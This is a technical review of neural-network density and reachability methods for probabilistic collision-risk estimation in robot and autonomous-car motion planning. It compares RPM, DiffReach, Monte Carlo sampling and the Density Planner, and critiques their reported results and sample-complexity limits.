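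In a closer comparison in an appendix, Meng and colleagues ran Sherlock, a tool for bounding a network's outputs, on the same learned flow map that they gave to RPM. Sherlock's sets grew to 16.5 times the hull's volume for the ground robot and 42.6 times for the tracking car, while RPM's stayed much more compact. Because both methods used the same network, this is good evidence that exact cells avoid a great deal of excess volume. But Sherlock also worked on systems that RPM could not handle.

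### How far each approach scales

RPM produced usable cells for only four of the ten test systems: the Van der Pol oscillator, the double integrator, the ground robot and the tracking car. None of them has more than four state variables. Meng and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical problems in the partitioning, which they say arise with many dimensions or a very large initial set. Dimension can't be the only cause, since RPM also failed on the Kraichnan–Orszag system, which has three variables, and on the inverted pendulum, which has four. Both have wide initial ranges. For the F-16 and the car platoon, the network could estimate densities, but the paper gives no way to turn them into collision probabilities. The later planners replaced RPM with a sampling method.

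Exact enumeration has remained slow. Vincent and Schwager applied RPM to a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. The model has only two state variables, but RPM took 44 hours to list its 93,298 cells.

Meanwhile, worst-case tools that may overestimate the reachable set have become much faster. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, which uses a graphics processor to compute guaranteed outer bounds. It encloses the reachable set at each step in a simple polynomial plus an interval that covers the error, and it bounds any neural network in the system between affine functions. The polynomials have a fixed size so that the processor can evaluate many candidate plans in parallel. Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on systems with up to 72 dimensions and used it for online planning, including on a real robot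 that pushes a T-shaped object.

With DiffReach, the 2021 criticism of worst-case analysis seems outdated on speed and weaker on conservatism. Shen and Chou still describe existing tools as often too conservative or too slow, and they acknowledge that overestimation can build up over long horizons in their own kind of calculation. They get tighter sets partly by penalising networks with large reachable sets during training, which changes the system they analyse. Their guarantee assumes that disturbances stay within known limits and that the model is right, but the model for the pushing task is a learned network. The guarantee also doesn't show which states in the set are likely.

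Random simulation can provide a probabilistic guarantee without any cells. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, start from a learned controller and a learned estimate of the states from which it can reach a target safely. They simulate N random pairs of nearby starts, record the greatest distance by which any pair drifts apart, and use it as a safety margin when they decide which states to certify. If

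N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities they fit, then with confidence 1 − β a new pair exceeds the margin with probability at most ε. For one margin, ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, this takes 1,582 pairs. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, and the authors demonstrated the method on a simulated drone race with 12 of them.

Very small risks still take many pairs to certify this way. At the same confidence, an ε of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, the ground robot's lowest collision probability, would require about 4.5 million. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that produced the samples, so a new initial distribution generally requires new simulations. RPM's cells can be reused for any ρ₀ within the training region, but the resulting probabilities have no comparable guarantee.

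## Planning paths with estimated collision risk

A planner has to compare many possible paths, so its density network needs the reference commands as extra inputs. For a car or a hovercraft, this makes seven to ten variables in total, far more than RPM could handle. In the 2022 case studies, Meng and colleagues therefore replaced the exact cells with random samples and built a planner that uses the resulting risk estimates.

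In their experiments, a tracking controller steers a car along a reference trajectory. Its starting position and heading are uncertain, and so are the disturbances that the model adds to the car's speed and turning commands. The Liouville equation applies with such disturbances only if they stay constant during a run.

### Estimating the risk of one path

For a given reference trajectory and time t, the method works as follows:

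1. Draw starting states uniformly from the support of ρ₀.
2. Use the network to predict each one's state at time t and the density there.
3. Take the convex hull of the predicted states as the reachable set.
4. Interpolate the density linearly between the predicted states.
5. Draw new points q uniformly inside the hull, and estimate the probability of being in obstacle O as

P_t(O) ≈ Σ_{q in O} ρ̂(q) / Σ_{all q} ρ̂(q),

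where ρ̂ is the interpolated density. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities over the hull add up to one, which RPM's forward sum did not guarantee. It also cancels any error that multiplies every density by the same factor. However, if the network overestimates the density in one region, the estimates for all other regions come out too low.

The total risk is the sum of these probabilities over all time steps and all obstacles. If every term is correct, the sum is an upper limit on the chance of a collision during the run and equals the expected number of time steps spent inside obstacles. If a typical colliding trajectory stays inside an obstacle for ten steps, the sum is ten times the collision probability. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) criticises this way of combining probabilities along a path as overly conservative, though for a safety check, overestimating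 the risk is better than underestimating it.

### Accepting or changing a path

An optimiser first computes a reference trajectory that reaches the goal within the vehicle's control limits and avoids the obstacles as far as possible. The planner divides this trajectory into segments and estimates the total risk of each one in turn. If the total is below 10⁻⁴, it accepts the segment. Otherwise it makes small changes to the reference commands and checks each candidate until one passes. The optimiser then plans the rest of the route from the end of the new segment, and the planner continues checking from there.

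With a threshold of zero, this would be ordinary worst-case planning.

Meng and colleagues limit the risk of the whole path when they define the planning problem, but their algorithm applies that limit to each segment separately. A path with ten segments could have a summed risk of almost 10⁻³ and still pass. Dividing the permitted risk among the segments would fix this.

The authors call the algorithm sound, meaning any path it returns is safe if there are enough samples and the density and reachable set are correct. They acknowledge that it isn't complete, because it can fail to find a safe path when one exists. The optimiser may find no solution, or none of the small changes may be safe enough. For the second problem they suggest raising the risk threshold, but this only makes it easier to accept a path.

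### Holes and edges

Meng and colleagues also remark that their method returns a probability of zero for any region the system cannot reach. This is not always true, because a convex hull can contain unreachable states.

Suppose the states at time t are spread evenly over a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer radius 1. The hull is then close to a full disc. Every sample has the same density, so the interpolation gives that density to the empty middle as well. The estimated probability of hitting an obstacle of radius 0.5 at the centre is therefore 25%, although the true value is zero.

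That error alone would only make a planner too cautious, but it also makes the method underestimate the risk on the ring, which is dangerous. If an obstacle covers a quarter of the ring, the true collision probability is 25%, but the method returns about 5% because it has assigned most of the probability to the hole. Drawing more samples doesn't help with either error.

Sampling can also miss the edges of the reachable set. If a protruding tip comes from 0.1% of the starting volume, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 uniform samples lands in it. An obstacle that touches only the tip can then get an estimated collision probability of zero even though the vehicle can reach it.

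These errors may be small in the paper's experiments, where the tracking controllers pull the states towards the reference trajectory and the plotted densities form compact clouds around it. The remark would still be safer if it were limited to convex reachable sets and an accurate network.

### The comparison with Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo methods estimate collision risk without a density, by simulating many runs from random starts and counting the collisions. Meng and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo estimation for a car on a fixed reference trajectory past several obstacles. They took the collision rate in 50 million simulated runs, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, as the true value.

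Monte Carlo gave no meaningful estimate until it had 64,000 samples, while the density method gave a usable one from 500. The Monte Carlo result is what one would expect, since 64,000 runs contain about three collisions on average and 500 runs almost never contain any. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, give the relative error of such an estimate as roughly

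1/√(mp),

for m runs and a small collision probability p. With 64,000 runs this is still 56%, and an error of 10% would take two million.

The abstract of the 2022 paper claims similar accuracy with "only 0.01X training samples". That is misleading, because the 500 samples are evaluations of a network already trained on 40,000 simulated trajectories. For one path, the total is therefore 40,500 samples, compared with 64,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The large reduction comes from reusing the network for other starting distributions and reference trajectories, since plain Monte Carlo needs new simulations each time.

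Using fewer samples also did not make the density method faster. With 512,000 points, it took 31.8 s and Monte Carlo took 14.1 s. With the 1,000 points that the planner uses, the density method took about 2 s. If Monte Carlo's time is proportional to the number of runs, 64,000 runs would take about 1.8 s. Simulating the car takes very little compute, so the network would have a clearer advantage with a slow simulator.

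Meng and colleagues attribute the run time mainly to the triangulation used for interpolation, which divides the hull into small simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). They expect the triangulation time to grow about quadratically with the number of points. The measured run time grew only about 16-fold for 512 times as many points, so something else must take up most of the time at small sample sizes. Two seconds is still slow for online use, because the training trajectories last only one second and the planner may have to check several candidates for each segment.

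Part of the gain in sample efficiency may not come from the learned density. The method draws starting states uniformly, so it samples unlikely starts much more often than a simulation that draws them from ρ₀. Monte Carlo can do this too, through importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes collisions more common and then weights each run to correct for the change. Janson and colleagues combined importance sampling with another variance-reduction technique to estimate small collision probabilities fast enough for real-time planning, although only for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise. Their method also estimates its own error, which the density method does not do. A comparison with importance sampling would have shown how much the learned density contributes.

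### Results in random environments

The authors then tested the planner on each vehicle in 20 environments with randomly placed obstacles. They measured feasibility, the share of environments in which a planner returned a path to the goal, and the average collision probability of the returned paths. The main alternative planners kept a fixed distance d from every obstacle.

For the car, the density planner had a feasibility of 0.94 and a collision rate of 0.000025. The distance rule with d = 0.2 did worse on both, at 0.88 and 0.000125. The original paths and those with d = 0.1 reached the goal slightly more often, but they collided roughly one time in ten, 3,772 to 4,574 times the density planner's rate.

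The most informative comparison is with a method that uses the same convex hull as the density planner but rejects every overlap with an obstacle. This method and the distance rule with d = 1.0 were about as safe as the density planner, but their feasibility was lower by 0.29 to 0.76. Because the first method and the density planner use the same hull, the comparison supports the idea that knowing the density lets a planner use space that a set alone would rule out. The hovercraft results followed a similar pattern.

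The advantage over d = 0.2 is less certain. With 20 environments, every feasibility value should be a multiple of 0.05, but 0.94 and 0.88 are not. They match 16 and 15 successes out of 17, and the other reported differences are also multiples of one seventeenth. If the authors counted 17 environments, the two planners' feasibility differs by one environment. The collision rates also cover only the paths that each planner returned, so they don't come from the same set of environments.

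Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the network has learned the motion and density perfectly and the simulator matches the real vehicle. They also note that the search is not guaranteed to converge, because convergence depends on how far and how finely the search varies the commands. They list computation time as another limit and suggest reducing it with fewer samples or nearest-neighbour interpolation.

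### The Density Planner

Lützow and colleagues describe the 2022 planner as "very near-sighted" because it repairs one segment at a time and stops at the first acceptable candidate. Their Density Planner instead adjusts the whole reference trajectory to reduce risk. It also accounts for uncertain obstacles, such as other road users.

The planner represents obstacles with occupancy maps, which divide the surroundings into grid cells and give the probability that an obstacle will occupy each cell at a given time. It predicts states and densities for sampled starts, assigns each predicted position to a cell, and averages the densities in each cell. It then scales these averages to add up to one and treats them as the probabilities that the car is in each cell. To get a collision probability for that time, it multiplies the car and obstacle probabilities for each cell and sums the products. This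 method avoids the convex hull and the slow triangulation. The multiplication assumes that the car and the obstacles move independently, so the estimate doesn't account for drivers who brake or swerve when they see the car.

To improve a path by gradient descent, the planner needs to know how a small change in the path would change the risk. Assigning samples to cells gives no such information, because a slight movement usually leaves a sample in the same cell. The authors therefore minimise a substitute cost. For each predicted position, they find the direction in which the obstacle probability falls fastest and mark a target point a short step away. The cost is

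J_C = Σ_t P_occ · ρ · (distance to the target point)²,

where P_occ is the obstacle probability at the predicted position. The full objective also includes the distance to the goal, the control effort and a penalty for leaving the permitted range of states.

The cost J_C is higher where the map is steeper, because the target point is further away there. It is therefore high near the sharp edge of an obstacle whose position is well known. Where the map is flat, the distance and the cost are both zero, even in the middle of a large obstacle. J_C still discourages collisions, because a path has to cross the edge to reach the middle, but it is not a probability, and a given value does not correspond to a fixed level of risk.

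The search starts with many random trajectories from the average starting state and ignores the uncertainty. It first steers them to the goal and considers collisions only later. It then refines the best one using sampled starting states and the predicted densities. Lützow (2022) identifies a flaw in this refinement in *Minimizing Collision Risk in Density-based Motion Planning*, the master's thesis behind the paper. The refinement draws more samples where the density is high and also weights each sample by its density, so likely states count twice, which is the wrong bias for a planner meant to avoid rare collisions.

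During the drive, the car follows the finished trajectory with a contraction controller, which is designed to make neighbouring trajectories converge. If the contraction condition holds at rate λ, the distance between the car and its reference is at most a constant times e^(−λt) times the initial distance. The authors train neural networks to represent both the controller and the measure of distance used in the contraction condition. Their method requires dynamics that are linear in the control inputs, but the rest of the planner would work with other controllers.

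The learned density has a much greater speed advantage here than in the 2022 comparison. Predicting ten-second trajectories and densities from 500 starting points took 0.3 s with the network and 11.6 s by integrating the equations.

### Tests in artificial and recorded traffic

Lützow and colleagues compared the Density Planner with model predictive control, which plans a short distance ahead, applies the first command and plans again. The standard version assumes perfect measurements, and the tube-based version also considers positions within a fixed radius of the planned path. Both planned one second ahead, while the Density Planner optimised the whole ten-second drive.

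They tested the planners in 50 artificial environments and 30 based on drone recordings of traffic at three German intersections. A planner failed if its final position was more than 4.5 m from the goal or if J_C exceeded 10. Lützow also counts leaving the permitted range of states as a failure. The table gives the results with perfect measurements. "Extra collision cost" is the average amount by which J_C exceeded the lowest value that any planner achieved in the same environment, excluding failed cases.

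| Planner | Failures, artificial | Extra collision cost, artificial | Failures, recorded traffic | Extra collision cost, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density Planner | 10% | 1.28 | 20% (6 of 30) | 0.26 |
| Standard predictive control | 22% | 0.47 | 53% | 1.90 |
| Tube-based, radius 0.5 m | 74% | 0.57 | 60% | 0.13 |

The Density Planner was clearly the most reliable at reaching the goal within the cost limit. With a biased heading sensor, its failure rate in the artificial environments rose only from 10% to 12%, while standard predictive control's rose from 22% to 50%.

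The Density Planner's average collision cost in the artificial environments was higher than that of the other methods. Lützow and colleagues attribute this to the exclusion of failures from the average. In crowded environments, the Density Planner often reached the goal at a fairly high cost that was still below 10, and these cases count towards its average. The other planners tended either to find a very safe path or to fail.

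This can't be the whole explanation, because the Density Planner took more risk, as measured by J_C, even where both it and standard predictive control found a path. The thesis lists the costs for each environment. In the 39 environments where both methods had a cost below 10, J_C averages about 1.35 for the Density Planner and 0.65 for predictive control. Lützow calls the density network the planner's "weakest point" and reports that poor predictions sometimes led to high collision costs.

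The thesis also supports the original argument against requiring complete safety. A predictive controller that had to keep the collision probability at zero found no valid path in 18 of 20 artificial environments. The solver may have missed paths that existed, but the result shows how restrictive the requirement is in crowded surroundings.

The main obstacle to practical use is the planning time. The Density Planner needed 131 s on average before the drive and about 0.001 s per control step during it. Standard predictive control needed no advance planning and took 0.12 s per step. The abstract correctly describes the online run time as "100 times smaller", but it omits the 131 s. Lützow points out that the traffic forecast would have to cover about 130 s plus the length of the drive. The planner would also need the car's starting distribution more than two minutes in advance.

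The traffic tests did not include this difficulty. The authors made the occupancy maps by adding uncertainty around each road user's recorded movements, so the maps were centred on where everyone really went. A real forecast of a busy intersection two minutes ahead would be far less accurate. The authors propose faster code or replanning over short horizons, and both would be necessary before the failure rates could be much of a guide to driving.

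### What endpoint samples can't recover cheaply

Both planners rely on a finite number of predicted future states. Two papers from 2026 show how hard it is to recover the shape of a reachable set from finitely many states. In both, an estimator is given only the endpoints of independent random trajectories. It must return a set accurate to a distance r, meaning that every point of the estimated set is within r of the true set, and vice versa.

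Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, proved that the number of samples needed in the worst case grows like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of state variables, T is the length of the run, and L limits how fast neighbouring states can move apart. Halving r therefore takes about 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 128 times as many in seven, however the endpoints are processed.

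Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, extended the result to initial sets with sharp corners and replaced L with a constant μ that is negative when the dynamics pull states together. Their lower limit is

N ≥ (1/2ρκ) · (e^(μT)R/2r)ⁿ · ln(1/2δ),

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, δ is the permitted chance of failure, κ describes how thin the set's corners are, and ρ is now the lowest sampling density relative to uniform sampling. Take uniform sampling, corners like those of a box, μ = 0, r = R/20 and δ = 5%. The limit is then about 460 samples in two dimensions, 184,000 in four and 1.5 billion in seven.

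Contraction greatly reduces the number of samples needed for a given accuracy, which is useful for vehicles with tracking controllers. In one two-dimensional test with μ = −1, the number fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 after 2.75 time units. But improving accuracy still takes more samples in higher dimensions. In simulations of a robot arm, halving the error took about 8 times as many samples with four state variables and 25 times as many with eight.

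The difficulty comes from distant, improbable regions, because an estimate can cover 99.99% of the probability and still miss a thin branch of the reachable set that extends into an obstacle. A claim that a region is unreachable, such as the 2022 remark about zero probabilities, depends on finding every such branch. An estimate of one collision probability doesn't, because missing a branch with a probability of 10⁻⁶ changes the estimate by at most 10⁻⁶. The Monte Carlo error, 1/√(mp), also doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

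The lower limit also doesn't apply directly to a method that learns the dynamics. It covers estimators that use only endpoints, and Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude algorithms with access to both the initial set and the dynamics. The 2022 planner is given the initial set and has a learned flow map from each start to its endpoint. With an accurate flow map, one could follow the boundary of the initial set forward to find the boundary of the reachable set, as Liu and colleagues do to measure errors in their two-dimensional tests. The 2022 method makes little use of this, because it builds its convex hull from the predicted endpoints alone. The flow map may also be inaccurate on a thin branch if few training trajectories led there.
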